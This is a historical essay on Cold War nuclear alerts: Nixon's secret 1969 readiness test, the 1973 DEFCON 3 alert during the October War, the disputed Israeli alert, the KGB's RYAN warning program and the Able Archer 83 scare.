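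The State Department's historians, who had access to the classified files, did not choose between the two theories. The Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* quotes their finding that the documents offer "no definitive explanation" and that both theories are after-the-fact explanations. In the State Department's *Sources*, they call the alert a special documentary challenge and describe collecting clues from Wheeler's files, Kissinger's papers and telephone transcripts, and Haldeman's diary. Nixon seems to have given the order in conversation, and his taping system did not exist until February 1971. Most of the people who wrote the surviving papers did not know the reason for the alert.

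The Vietnam explanation is still clearly the stronger one. The evidence about China shows a possible motive but does not connect it to Nixon's order. Haldeman, by contrast, wrote down Kissinger's stated purpose during the alert. One of the five measures Nixon approved was shadowing ships on their way to North Vietnam, which would make little sense as a way to protect China. The historians' caution is reasonable in a narrower sense, because Haldeman's entry gives Kissinger's account of the purpose, not Nixon's. Nixon may also have liked the idea that one alert could worry Moscow about both Vietnam and China.

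### What Moscow noticed

American intelligence agencies watched for a Soviet response throughout the test. On 27 October the CIA reported that only a few Soviet and Chinese military moves had been unusual enough to be possible responses, and that only one activity, which censors removed from the released text, seemed clearly related to the test. It saw no signs of "acute concern", such as a general alert or a nationwide halt to flying.

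Even the visible reactions had other possible causes. On 21 October two Soviet missile ships in the Red Sea turned around and headed for the waters off Somalia, where three American ships had gathered. The next day the Joint Chiefs noted that the Soviet navy was aware of the American ships, and recommended continuing the exercise. But Somalia's president had been assassinated on 15 October, and a coup took place on the day the Soviet ships turned. The CIA thought the Soviet ships were probably reacting at least partly to the American ships, but as a local matter and not as a sign of a worldwide alert. China also went on alert, and the CIA could not tell whether it was reacting to the American activity, to the Soviet Union (the two countries had opened border talks on 20 October), or to something else.

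When Dobrynin asked to see Nixon in mid-October, Kissinger told Haldeman it might mean a "big break" on Vietnam. By 20 October he was less hopeful. He told Governor Nelson Rockefeller of New York that there was a 30 percent chance of success, and about eighty minutes later he told his mentor Fritz Kraemer that "something we are doing" had a 10 percent chance. He did not name the alert in either call, though the State Department's notes to Wheeler's memorandum treat both remarks as references to it. Dobrynin had consistently objected to linking Vietnam with other business between the two countries, and his request to see Nixon brought no change in that policy. Burr and Kimball conclude that the alert had no effect on Moscow's Vietnam policy or on Hanoi's position in Paris. By 2015 they had found no evidence from the Soviet side, including memoirs, that Soviet leaders had known about the alert.

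The signal was hard to read because the United States gave no public explanation for it. In his 1962 speech, Kennedy told Khrushchev what the alert was about and what would end it. In 1969, Soviet analysts would have had to connect a quiet airfield in Nebraska or a destroyer near Haiphong with a vague remark about a train. They also knew about a large American command exercise in the same weeks, which was a possible innocent explanation.

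The White House's requirements made the problem worse. Nixon had to frighten people to seem reckless, but his staff ruled out anything threatening, expensive or public. A Soviet analyst applying Grabo's rule that expensive and disruptive steps are better evidence than cheap ones would have leaned toward calling the alert a bluff. Kissinger nevertheless used an alert as a signal again in 1973.

### Risks of a quiet alert

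Sagan and Suri judge the alert dangerous as well as ineffective, and describe it as "loosely coupled" to Nixon's orders. They found that officials resisted some orders, ignored or altered others, and often carried them out only in part. Some commanders interpreted their orders more vigorously than necessary, in ways that suited their own organizations.

The documents show that Wheeler dropped the shadowing of Soviet ships to save money until Kissinger and Haig insisted on it. Meanwhile, he asked the commanders to suggest further measures, and they did. Admiral John McCain, the Pacific commander, proposed following up submarine contacts and raising the readiness of fleet units. He advised against more reconnaissance flights near the Soviet Union because of the risk to the aircraft, and the Pentagon also ruled them out. But the commanders did not know what the measures were for, so they had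 a poor basis for judging which risks were worth taking.

High Heels 69, an exercise in the same weeks, created another danger. According to *JCS Exercise* (Behr, 1969), it was meant to rehearse rising tension, general war and the period after it. Its practice messages would therefore have called for the use of nuclear weapons. An official of the Defense Intelligence Agency warned that if the Soviets intercepted one while also seeing real movements, radio silence and grounded aircraft, the combination "could cause a hazardous situation." The heavy traffic might also delay real messages about Soviet reactions. Laird wanted to postpone the readiness test, but Kissinger refused, so Laird limited High Heels to officials in the Washington area.

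Haig, however, saw High Heels as a useful cover story. General Andrew Goodpaster, the American commander in Europe, had warned that allies would ask what was happening, who had ordered it and why. Haig proposed telling them that the measures were additions to the exercise. This would have encouraged allies to link the alert to the exercise, as the intelligence official feared Moscow would.

### Real readiness without a plan to attack

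A Soviet analyst with a good list of warning indicators could have checked off many of them in October 1969. SAC had stopped its training flights, bombers had weapons aboard, submarines were at sea, and at the end of the test armed B-52s were in the air. These measures did make American forces readier to strike, but an analyst who inferred that they were about to strike would have been wrong.

Better spying might not have corrected the mistake. If Moscow had stolen a copy of the first orders, it would have read that the United States was testing its response to a possible confrontation with the Soviet Union, and most of the officers who received those orders could not have explained them. Missing indicators would have helped only a little, because the unchanged DEFCON was consistent with both a bluff and an attempt to hide preparations for a surprise attack.

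The number of indicators was also misleading. The signs of preparation appeared together because Nixon had ordered them. Seeing many at once made chance an unlikely explanation, but each additional grounded squadron was only further evidence of the order and gave almost no indication of what he meant to do next.

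## The worldwide American alert of October 1973

Four years after the secret test, Kissinger led another alert that he wanted Moscow to notice, this time during a war. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. By the third week, Israeli troops threatened to encircle Egypt's Third Army, about 20,000 men on the east bank of the Suez Canal. Kissinger, now secretary of state as well as national security adviser, flew to Moscow, where he and the Soviet leadership under Leonid Brezhnev agreed on a ceasefire. The UN Security Council adopted it on 22 October, but both sides largely ignored it.

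Kissinger was partly responsible for this. On his way home he stopped in Tel Aviv and told Prime Minister Golda Meir that she would not get "violent protests from Washington" if something happened during his flight, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, a chapter of an official history. Burr (2003), in *The October War and U.S. Policy*, calls this a "virtual green light" for Israel to violate the ceasefire. Kissinger expected a few extra hours of fighting, but the Israelis kept fighting and tightened their encirclement of the Third Army.

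### From Brezhnev's letter to the American reply

On 24 October President Anwar Sadat of Egypt publicly called for American and Soviet troops to guarantee the ceasefire. Early that evening Kissinger told Ambassador Dobrynin that the United States would veto any resolution calling for such troops. At 9:35 p.m. Dobrynin telephoned with a letter for Nixon. The letter, *Message From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon* (Brezhnev, 1973), proposed that the two countries urgently send troops to Egypt together. If Nixon refused, Moscow would urgently have "to consider the question of taking appropriate steps unilaterally."

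In the letter, Brezhnev threatened only to consider acting alone, and he presented joint action as good for détente, the two countries' effort to improve relations. Kissinger saw a much graver threat. In his memoirs he called the letter one of the most serious challenges a Soviet leader had ever made to an American president, and he found even the salutation, "Mr. President", peremptory. He wanted a response that would shock Moscow into dropping the idea of acting alone.

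The table gives Washington time. SAC's log used Greenwich time, which was four hours ahead.

| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 24 October, 9:35 p.m. | Dobrynin reads Brezhnev's letter to Kissinger | U.S. Department of Defense |
| about 10:40 p.m. | Kissinger opens a meeting in the White House Situation Room | U.S. Department of Defense |
| 11:41 p.m. | Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, orders DEFCON 3 worldwide | U.S. Department of Defense |
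| 25 October, 12:30 a.m. | SAC logs the worldwide alert | Strategic Air Command |
| 12:55 a.m. | The Joint Chiefs order B-52s home from Guam | Strategic Air Command |
| 3:37 a.m. | SAC logs word from the Joint Chiefs that the reply is "not yet firm" | Strategic Air Command |
| 5:40 a.m. | The reply to Brezhnev goes out in Nixon's name | U.S. Department of Defense |
| 8 a.m. | Kissinger gives Nixon a detailed briefing | U.S. Department of Defense |

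(The 49 minutes between Moorer's order and SAC's entry may be the time it took to relay the order, or the two records may time different steps.)

The forces were therefore moving well before the diplomats had finished. According to the 3:37 a.m. entry, the American response already "included signal of elevation in force readiness". The letter explaining the signal, which warned that unilateral Soviet action would have "incalculable consequences", left two hours later, nearly six hours after Moorer's order. During those hours, Soviet officers could observe an American nuclear alert without any official statement of its purpose.

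The group also worried that Moscow might not notice the DEFCON change in time. Just after midnight, the group ordered the carrier *John F. Kennedy* into the Mediterranean and sent the *Franklin D. Roosevelt* to join a third carrier south of Crete. It also alerted the 82nd Airborne Division for possible deployment.

### The evidence of Soviet intervention

Moorer gave the group three military reasons to take the letter seriously. Seven Soviet airborne divisions were on alert. The Soviet airlift of supplies to the Arab states had suddenly stopped a few days earlier, which could mean that the Soviets were preparing the transport aircraft to carry troops. Soviet ships were still delivering heavy cargo that those troops might use. At a press conference on 26 October, Secretary of Defense Schlesinger spoke of "a plethora of indicators" and added that the Soviet navy had doubled its presence in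 the Mediterranean.

American officials feared a Soviet landing in Egypt, which Kissinger guessed would involve 5,000 or 6,000 troops. None of the signs pointed to a nuclear attack on the United States. Each sign also had another possible explanation. The airlift could have paused because the ceasefire had reduced the need for it, and the ships could have been carrying replacements for the Arab armies' losses. The alert of the airborne divisions was harder to explain away, but the Soviet government might have ordered it only to make its threat look credible, as Nixon had done with his bombers in 1969.

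Schlesinger suggested at the meeting that Moscow might be using the threat to exert pressure, which was close to the truth. Kissinger offered several motives, including that the Soviets felt cheated by the Israeli violations. He knew better than anyone else in the room why they might feel that way, because of what he had told Meir. As of 23 October, Schlesinger did not know about Kissinger's part in the violations. The U.S. Department of Defense history lists William Colby, the director of central intelligence, as present at the meeting but reports no estimate from him of how likely a Soviet landing was.

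Intelligence that the Soviet Union was delivering nuclear weapons to Egypt may well have added to the alarm, but it is doubtful that it caused the alert. JTA, a news agency, described declassified CIA briefings as showing that it did, and the historian Tim Naftali, who reviewed the papers, wrote that American intelligence had detected a suspicious Soviet ship. However, the official history's account of Moorer's warnings that night focuses on Brezhnev's letter and does not mention the ship. Schlesinger did not mention it in public either, though secrecy could explain that.

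Recent experience probably made the group readier to believe the worst. On 3 October the Defense Intelligence Agency had judged that Syrian troop movements and Egyptian readiness were coincidental and "not designed to lead to major hostilities". Egypt and Syria attacked three days later. Schlesinger defended the agencies at his press conference by saying that intentions are much harder to read than capabilities. The same officials faced that difficulty on 24 October, when they had evidence of Soviet capabilities but had to guess at Soviet intentions.

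### Nixon's part in the decision

Nixon told reporters on 26 October that he had ordered the alert himself, "shortly after midnight on Thursday". In his memoirs, he wrote that he learned of Brezhnev's letter from his chief of staff, Alexander Haig, and asked Haig and Kissinger to meet and plan a firm reaction, "even the shock of a military alert". The Nixon Foundation (2014) also says that Nixon raised the alert level.

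The telephone transcripts make it hard to believe Nixon's later claim that he had requested the meeting. Soon after the letter arrived, Kissinger asked Haig whether he should wake the president, and Haig said no. At 10:20 p.m. Haig asked whether Kissinger had spoken to Nixon. Kissinger said he had not, because Nixon "would just start charging around" before they had analyzed the situation. By then they were discussing where to hold the meeting. Haig wanted it at the White House instead of the State Department, and Kissinger agreed. According to the official history, the location made it easier to argue that Kissinger was acting under the president's authority.

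One piece of testimony supports Nixon. Schlesinger remembered Haig leaving the meeting from time to time and returning to say that the president had or had not agreed to something. The U.S. Department of Defense history suggests that either Haig was pretending to consult Nixon or Schlesinger misremembered in a way that preserved the fiction of presidential control. It concludes that Nixon was asleep, that Haig told him the next morning what had happened, and that Nixon then approved it.

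The evidence that Nixon's aides chose not to ask him is much stronger than the evidence that he was incapacitated, as some accounts say. He was in a bad state. Four days earlier he had forced the dismissal of Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating Watergate, and Democrats in Congress were calling for his impeachment. He was reportedly drinking heavily. When he telephoned Kissinger on the evening of the 24th, he said that his enemies wanted to kill him and that "I may physically die." But nobody tried to wake him, so nobody found out whether he could have made the decision.

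No elected official took part. Vice President Spiro Agnew had resigned on 10 October, and Congress had not yet confirmed Gerald Ford as his successor. Schlesinger probably had the formal authority to give the order, but he and Kissinger also had a political reason for acting without Nixon. Both thought that the Soviets were exploiting Watergate (Kissinger said the Soviets had found "a cripple facing impeachment") and that a prompt response would prove the Soviets wrong.

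### What happened to the forces

SAC prepared a strike force of over a thousand aircraft, according to the U.S. Department of Defense history. The figure probably includes tankers, since SAC had 463 bombers and 622 tankers at the end of June. The alert could add much less to the missile force because most of it stood ready every day. SAC continued some of its routine work during the alert. It told units to keep sending aircraft for scheduled maintenance, did not recall reconnaissance personnel from leave, and decided not to restore five missile sites in Wyoming that it had emptied for modernization.

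An SR-71 reconnaissance aircraft took off from New York State at 2 a.m. to photograph targets in the Middle East. It landed at 1:13 p.m., too late to help the group decide whether to order the alert.

According to the official history, the group recalled 75 B-52s from Guam. Strategic Air Command (SAC) counted 71, of which 26 were to go to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana and 15 to each of three other bases. The first took off about twelve hours after the order. The recall was a visible signal but did little for immediate readiness, because SAC normally allowed returning units 12 days before their first nuclear alert. During the crisis, SAC told the receiving bases to put the aircraft on alert first and finish the training later. Some of the older B-52Ds stayed on Guam. Crews there loaded them with nuclear weapons, according to a photo caption in Air & Space's *These are the steps to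 follow right before you hear "Incoming!"*

SAC had already wanted many of these aircraft back before the alert. Nearly two weeks earlier, its commander, General John Meyer, had recommended bringing home about 100 B-52s, citing the uncertain situation in the Middle East, and the Joint Chiefs had proposed a withdrawal of similar size in June. Within days of the alert, SAC ordered another 16 bombers home. The recall was both a crisis measure and a delayed withdrawal from the Vietnam War, so a Soviet analyst could have misread it as purely a response to the crisis.

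The alert exposed a gap in SAC's arrangements for surviving an attack. SAC always kept one flying command post in the air with a general aboard, who could take over if an attack destroyed its headquarters in Nebraska. At DEFCON 3 its plan required eight more generals, five at headquarters and three at Ellsworth Air Force Base in South Dakota. The alert created so many other jobs for generals that there were not enough of them, so SAC named officers for the posts but let them stay at their normal stations, on call by telephone. This worked at headquarters, where the aircraft were close by, but not at Ellsworth. General Ray Sitton, SAC's operations chief, concluded that the shortage there would have "inhibited" several emergency operations, including a positive control launch, a precautionary takeoff of the bombers, according to Strategic Air Command. In December SAC reduced the requirement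 to six generals and tied it to specific jobs.

The order had made bombers readier while part of the system for controlling them existed only in plans. A surprise attack in those two days was very unlikely, but SAC learned only through a real alert, more than a decade after the Cuban crisis, that its plan required more generals than it could supply.

### Secrecy, allies and standing down

Kissinger wanted Moscow to notice the alert without the American public learning of it, and he asked Moorer whether the military could do it discreetly. Moorer said yes. Schlesinger looked at him "in amazement", because the order affected a couple of million people, and many air-defense reservists would get telephone calls at home. SAC told its commanders at 6 a.m. to make no comment to the press. After three hours' sleep, Kissinger learned from the radio that the alert was public. At his noon press conference,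 he angrily rejected suggestions that the administration had staged it to distract people from Watergate.

Washington had consulted only Britain in advance. The other NATO allies complained to the American ambassador to the alliance, Donald Rumsfeld, who would raise the worldwide alert level in 2001. Burr reports that Kissinger, already furious at West European governments for not supporting American policy, called them "jackals".

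After the press conference Schlesinger asked whether he could lower the alert level. Kissinger told him to wait until midnight, because lowering it right after the UN voted on a new ceasefire would make the alert look like a pressure tactic. The accidental alarm at Kincheloe happened late that afternoon, shortly before SAC began to unwind some measures in the evening. SAC canceled the dispatch of missile warhead maintenance teams and stopped sending advance parties to the airfields where its bombers would have dispersed. Its alert force was back to normal by about 3 p.m. on 26 October.

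### How Moscow read the alert

Dobrynin learned of the alert from American radio before Brent Scowcroft, Kissinger's deputy, telephoned him. Kissinger also learned from the radio that the alert had leaked. Dobrynin (1973), in *Supplement to the Record of a Conversation with Kissinger's Deputy, Scowcroft*, interpreted the reports as a White House attempt to create tension, not as a sign that the United States was about to attack. He thought the White House wanted to draw attention away from Israel's conduct and Nixon's troubles at home, and that it expected to claim later that firmness had stopped the Soviet Union.

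Dobrynin advised a political answer. He proposed using the Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War, which the two countries had signed in June, to publicly ask Nixon to explain the alert. He also wanted Moscow to accept a proposal for joint observers and to say that it was still ready to contribute troops to a UN force. He wrote that it was important not to leave the impression that Moscow had yielded to American pressure. Dobrynin passed on Brezhnev's written answer of 25 October (Dobrynin, 1973, *Record of a Conversation with US Secretary of State H. Kissinger*). Brezhnev began by disputing Nixon's claim that Israel had stopped fighting, saying that Israeli aircraft were bombing the city of Ismailia when the American letter reached Moscow.

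Several members of the Politburo, the Soviet Communist Party's ruling committee, had helped to draft the letter of 24 October. According to the U.S. Department of Defense history, however, Brezhnev added the threat of unilateral action himself, as a bluff to make Washington enforce the ceasefire jointly with Moscow. Kissinger had supposed that hard-liners forced Brezhnev to make the threat. When news of the alert arrived, some members advised mobilizing Soviet forces, but Brezhnev refused, saying of Nixon, "Let him cool down and explain the nuclear alert first." He suspected that the president's nerves were strained, and he did not want to ruin détente or repeat Khrushchev's brinkmanship.

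Watergate affected each side's judgment differently. Kissinger's group assumed that Moscow saw a weakened president it could exploit. Soviet leaders understood the scandal poorly and could hardly imagine that it might bring down a president. Dobrynin, who followed it more closely, treated it mainly as an explanation for the alert. This misreading was fortunate because an alert that looked nervous or staged for a domestic audience gave Brezhnev less reason to respond with an alert of his own.

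### Did the alert prevent a Soviet intervention?

Kissinger thought the alert had worked, and events fit his view, since no large Soviet force went to Egypt. Barry Blechman and Douglas Hart made the more careful case in *The Political Utility of Nuclear Weapons* (1982), arguing that the alert showed Moscow how much Washington thought was at stake and raised the danger of a confrontation that neither side could fully control.

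Writers with more access to Soviet participants mostly disagree. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein argued in *We All Lost the Cold War* (1994) that Soviet leaders had not intended to send combat troops, so the alert had nothing to deter. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, reached a similar judgment in *Détente and Confrontation*. The official history agrees that Brezhnev was bluffing and adds that the Soviet Union had no serious contingency plans for intervening in the Middle East.

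The skeptics have the better case, although Soviet officials' later recollections may exaggerate their restraint. Brezhnev might also have changed his mind if Israel had destroyed the Third Army. But Washington was removing that motive by pressing Israel to let food and other non-military supplies reach the army, and the Security Council called for UN observers and peacekeepers. Dobrynin had already guessed that Sadat would probably accept troops from neutral countries instead. These steps gave Moscow much of what it wanted without a landing, so it is hard to credit the alert with the result.

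The advice to mobilize is the clearest known Soviet reaction to the alert, and it was the opposite of what Kissinger intended. If Brezhnev had accepted it, American analysts would have seen new Soviet preparations a few hours after sending their warning, and would probably have taken them as proof that the threat was real.

Nixon also made it harder for Brezhnev to back away quietly. At his press conference he called the episode the most difficult crisis since 1962 and used it to argue for staying in office. Kissinger feared that this public humiliation would provoke Brezhnev, so he had Haig telephone Dobrynin to smooth things over. In a later message, *Hotline Message From President Nixon to Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev*, Nixon quoted Brezhnev's threat back to him and told him that his words "were taken seriously here in Washington".

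### The disputed Israeli nuclear alert

Israel may have readied nuclear weapons earlier in the same war. Its first counterattacks failed badly, and by the third day Meir and her defense minister, Moshe Dayan, feared defeat. Seymour Hersh, the journalist who had revealed the 1969 test, claimed in *The Samson Option* (1991) that Israeli leaders then put nuclear forces on alert and used the threat to make Washington send arms.

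*The Israeli "Nuclear Alert" of 1973* (2013), a study by Elbridge Colby, Avner Cohen and colleagues for the research organization CNA, draws on American archives and interviews with former officials. It concludes that Israel probably took some precautionary steps early in the war, apparently involving its Jericho missiles, and that a few American officials knew of them. But it finds no good evidence that Israel was trying to blackmail Washington or that the activity changed American policy.

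The timing of the airlift supports those who doubt that an Israeli nuclear threat prompted it. The first American military transport left for Israel on the evening of 13 October, about five days after the supposed threat. Israel's heavy losses, a large Soviet airlift to the other side, and Nixon's view that Washington would be blamed as much for three aircraft as for 300 could explain the decision without such a threat. The Jericho activity is harder to interpret. Crews might have been protecting the missiles from attack or preparing to fire them. Israel has never publicly acknowledged having nuclear weapons, so the records that could settle the question remain closed.

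## Soviet alerts, the RYAN warning program and Able Archer, 1962 to 1984

The Soviet Union seldom put its nuclear forces on alert during the Cold War, even though most of its bombers, submarines and shorter-range weapons needed hours or days of preparation before use. Brezhnev's refusal to mobilize in October 1973 was consistent with this practice.

Soviet forces used four levels of readiness, called Constant Combat Readiness, Increased Combat Readiness, Threat of War and Full Combat Readiness. According to *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, Moscow added a fifth condition in January 1983, called "Surprise Enemy Attack Using Weapons of Mass Destruction in Progress". Commanders could declare it from any of the other four, and units would then disperse, take shelter and prepare to launch. Like the American state of Defense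 Emergency, the fifth condition was a reaction to tactical warning.

The table gives the Board's picture of Soviet forces around 1980.

| Force | Day-to-day state | Time to make the rest ready |
|---|---|---|
| Silo missiles | About 95 percent ready to launch within minutes | Not given |
| Missile submarines | 15 to 18 percent on patrol or in transit | Several days |
| Long-range bombers | None on runway alert | Many hours, perhaps days |
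| Tactical missile brigades | In garrison | A day or more |

The Board thought this posture followed from how Soviet planners expected a nuclear war to start. They expected a political crisis to lead to conventional fighting, then to nuclear war in Europe, and only then to strikes between continents, which would leave several days to bring their forces to readiness. The planners may also have trusted their intelligence services to notice if a society as open as the United States began preparing for war. The silo missiles, which carried about 4,500 of more than 7,000 strategic weapons, were a hedge in case these expectations were wrong.

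Moscow therefore depended on strategic warning to save its bombers and most of its submarines. From 1980 it tried to reduce that dependence. Submarines on duty had been required to be able to launch within four hours of an order, but sometime between 1982 and 1985 they became able to launch within 20 minutes. Submarines under repair had to be ready in 48 hours instead of eight days. Lower-level naval officers reportedly considered the new times unrealistic because they strained maintenance and would be hard to sustain.

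Few Soviet alerts after 1962 are known. In a study of inadvertent nuclear war, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) list alerts during the 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia and parts of the early 1980s, especially the weeks around the Soviet shooting-down of a Korean airliner in September 1983 and a NATO exercise that November. Moscow ordered the 1968 invasion itself, so that alert was probably meant to guard against a Western response.

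Outsiders had to infer all of these alerts, and their accounts don't always agree. In 1984, for example, the Soviet army did not send its trucks to help with the harvest. The Board wrote that this had last happened before the 1968 invasion, but according to a CIA memorandum in the State Department's *Editorial Note* (2021), it was the first time since the Second World War.

### How one side's alert becomes the other side's warning

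Suppose country A sees an ambiguous sign and disperses its bombers as a precaution. Country B's analysts have bomber dispersal on their list of indicators, so they report it, and B sends its submarines to sea. A's analysts see the empty piers and conclude their first suspicion was right. Nobody has made an obvious mistake, but A is treating a reaction to its own alert as new evidence of B's intentions.

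The political scientist Paul Bracken argued in *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (1983) that modern sensors and communications had joined the American and Soviet forces into one tightly coupled system. Each side would quickly detect the other's alert and take protective measures, even if the alert's meaning was unclear. Those measures would trigger others, and the alerts could spread from ships to aircraft and missiles. He compared the danger to the mobilizations of 1914.

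In *Strategic Command and Control* (1985), Blair argued that the American command system was more fragile than the weapons it controlled, so a fairly small attack might leave surviving forces without orders. This put pressure on leaders to launch before an attack arrived. It also gave them a reason to alert early, by moving to shelters or sending up airborne command posts, and an adversary would find those steps especially alarming.

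In "Nuclear Alerts and Crisis Management" (1985), Sagan examined the American alerts of 1960, 1962 and 1973 and found no spiral of the kind Bracken feared. Leaders had often avoided matching the other side's moves, and Soviet alerts in particular had been smaller than American ones or had not happened at all. Sagan did not conclude that alerts were safe, because past Soviet restraint was a poor guarantee of restraint in a crisis where Moscow had stronger forces and more to fear from waiting.

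The disagreement is partly about the ratio of each side's response to the move it answers. If each response is half as large as the previous move, a first move of size 100 brings a response of 50, then 25, and the whole exchange adds up to about 200. If each response is 20 percent larger than the previous move, the sixth move is about two and a half times the first, and the moves keep growing. Bracken and Blair gave reasons why the ratio might rise above one, but in Sagan's cases it stayed well below one.

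### RYAN: a score for the danger of attack

By the time these works appeared, the KGB, the Soviet intelligence and security service, had spent several years building a system to detect an American first move. The system was called RYAN, from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack", or VRYAN, with an extra letter for "surprise". The name covered both a computer model and a worldwide effort to collect warning signs.

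The KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s and began running it in 1979. The agency told the Politburo that the superpower balance had become too complex to assess without the model. The Board describes a database of 40,000 weighted military, political and economic elements, reportedly chosen from factors that Soviet experts considered decisive in the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning agency supplied secret figures on the Soviet budget, labor force and currency reserves.

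The program expressed Soviet power as a percentage of American power:

- At 70, the Soviet Union would have a comfortable margin.
- At 60, it would be safe from an American first strike.
- At 45, the score the model gave for 1984, it was well below the safe level.
- At 40, it would be dangerously inferior, and the KGB and military leaders would tell the political leadership that they could not guarantee the country's security.

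The Politburo reportedly received results once a month. The declassified report contains a claim, with its source blacked out, that Moscow would launch a pre-emptive attack within weeks of the score falling below 40. The Board found no sign that anyone had tied the model to war plans and could not establish how much the scores influenced the Politburo. It suspected that Soviet leaders took the scores seriously because nearly all the top leaders had trained as engineers.

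The model's basic weakness was that it measured relative strength, not American intentions. The KGB treated a low score as a warning because it assumed that Washington might attack if it gained a decisive lead, but data on budgets and missiles could not test that assumption. A few years of poor Soviet growth would have lowered the score and made war look closer, even if American plans had not changed.

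### The list of signs

The collection effort began in May 1981, when Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a conference of senior officers that the new American administration was actively preparing for war. He gave a special institute until November to write the first requirements for KGB stations abroad, though it protested that it needed more time. In February 1983 the KGB cabled its station chiefs that the work had "acquired an especial degree of urgency", according to a CIA article. By then NATO was about to deploy American Pershing II missiles in West Germany. Soviet officers calculated that these would leave Moscow about eight minutes' warning. They believed the missile could fly 2,500 kilometers, but its actual range was 1,800, too short to reach Moscow from its planned bases.

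The instructions sent to London that month listed 20 tasks, including checking the stocks in blood banks and watching the heads of churches and banks. Officers in the United States had to track the movement of gold, jewelry and rare paintings. The London station had to report every two weeks even if it had found nothing. Moscow believed only seven to ten days would pass between NATO's preliminary decision and the attack.

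East German files show how the list of indicators grew. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, presents a KGB catalog from November 1984 with 292 indicators in five groups: political, military, intelligence, civil defense and economic. Some were sensible. For example, Soviet officers had correctly identified the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war. Others were based on what the Warsaw Pact would do in the same position, such as stockpile oil and slaughter large numbers of cattle. Nate Jones thinks the full catalog makes the program look more rational than the shorter version known earlier did. Benjamin Fischer, a retired CIA officer, calls the approach anachronistic and suspects that the KGB was reusing lessons from the German invasion of 1941, when armies needed weeks to assemble.

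East Germany's foreign intelligence service reported in 1986 that it could cover 226 of the 292 indicators, "albeit in varying degrees". Fischer found no sign in the service's files that anybody had ranked the indicators, weighted them or decided how many would add up to a warning. This seems to contradict the Board's account of 40,000 weighted elements. The simplest explanation is that the weights belonged to the model of national strength, and that human analysts handled the signs of attack separately. But *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) says that the database also included indicators reported by agents, and nobody outside Russia has seen its contents.

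### Reports that officers did not believe

Most of what the West learned about RYAN in the 1980s came from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for British intelligence. He described "a vicious circle of intelligence collection and assessment". KGB headquarters required officers to report alarming information even if they doubted it, then became alarmed by the reports and asked for more.

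According to the Board, none of the London station's officers who worked on political reporting for RYAN believed that an attack was near, and two of them complained to their chief that Moscow was mistaken. They also suspected that their station was partly to blame, because it had sent alarmist reports to satisfy the demand. Gordievsky said the station at first ignored the requirements and began sending such material in the summer of 1983, once it was clear that headquarters was serious.

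An alarming report is evidence of a threat only if officers are less likely to send it when nothing is wrong. If they would send it either way, receiving more such reports adds no evidence. American agencies may have made the problem worse. The FBI noted that some double agents had passed the Soviets material that could imply a plan for a pre-emptive attack.

Some officials involved in RYAN recognized that its indicators could mislead them. In August 1984 the KGB's Lev Shapkin told Markus Wolf, the East German foreign intelligence chief, that the indicators needed revision and that there was a problem of "not getting deceived". Wolf wrote that analysts had to keep checking whether a development really was a crisis. He also doubted that the KGB could get its computer plans working.

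The circle did not always produce alarm, though. Vadim Bakatin, the last head of the KGB, said that RYAN amounted to regular reports that a given country was not about to drop nuclear bombs. The monthly summaries in the East German files run from August 1986 to April 1989, so they cannot show what stations were telling Moscow in November 1983.

### Able Archer 83

Able Archer was an annual NATO exercise in which headquarters from Turkey to England practiced the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Staff officers exchanged messages, and most of the forces were simulated. The Board dates the 1983 exercise to 7–11 November, but a British report gives 2–11 November. The exercise ended a larger series of maneuvers in which, according to Jones and colleagues, 170 flights carried 19,000 American soldiers to Europe under radio silence.

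The 1983 exercise had several new features. In earlier years the imaginary forces had started at General Alert, but this time messages moved them from normal readiness through each alert phase. NATO had also changed its message formats and procedures. Some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads. An eavesdropper would therefore have heard NATO practicing an alert in an unfamiliar format, while Andropov, now the Soviet leader, was gravely ill.

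Soviet intelligence routinely monitored Able Archer, but the reaction in 1983 was much larger than usual and included more than 36 intelligence flights. On 8 or 9 November Moscow sent a telegram asking KGB stations in Western Europe to report on a raised alert at American bases, although there was no such alert. Gordievsky thought the telegram implied that the countdown to a first strike might have begun.

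The military measures had started earlier, on the evening of 2 November, when Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany went on heightened alert with orders to arm one squadron in each regiment and keep it at 30 minutes' notice to "destroy first-line enemy targets". If every regiment complied, at least 108 aircraft were involved. One squadron asked to leave off its jamming pods because of an unexpected weight problem, which suggested to American analysts that it was carrying weapons it had never loaded before. In Poland, the alert of the Soviet 4th Air Army included "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". Jones and colleagues add that helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would deliver them, and that Soviet aircraft flew only intelligence missions from 4 to 10 November.

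American intelligence took about a week to notice the halt in flying, which had an innocent explanation at each stage. The alert began on a Wednesday night, two days without flying led into a weekend, and the Monday was 7 November, the anniversary of the Russian Revolution.

### Perroots's decision

On the morning of 5 November, Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the American air forces in Europe, read a signals intelligence report about the alert in East Germany. He told his commander, General Billy Minter, that the alert was probably a reaction to Able Archer. Minter asked whether they should ready more of their real forces. Perroots answered that they should watch carefully, but that the evidence did not justify a real alert. Minter did not raise readiness, and the Soviet units returned to normal several days later.

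Perroots described the exchange in a memorandum of January 1989, as he retired as head of the Defense Intelligence Agency. He used good judgment in asking for stronger evidence before recommending a step that Soviet observers would see. But he had not known about the nuclear preparations in Poland, which a more highly classified report described only in December. He wrote that he was "uncertain what advice" he would have given if he had known in time. He also learned later that KGB analysts expected the West to attack from a NATO alert stage called Orange. When Minter asked his question, the exercise was simulating Orange and American bases were practicing loading aircraft, so real loading would have fitted the KGB's prediction.

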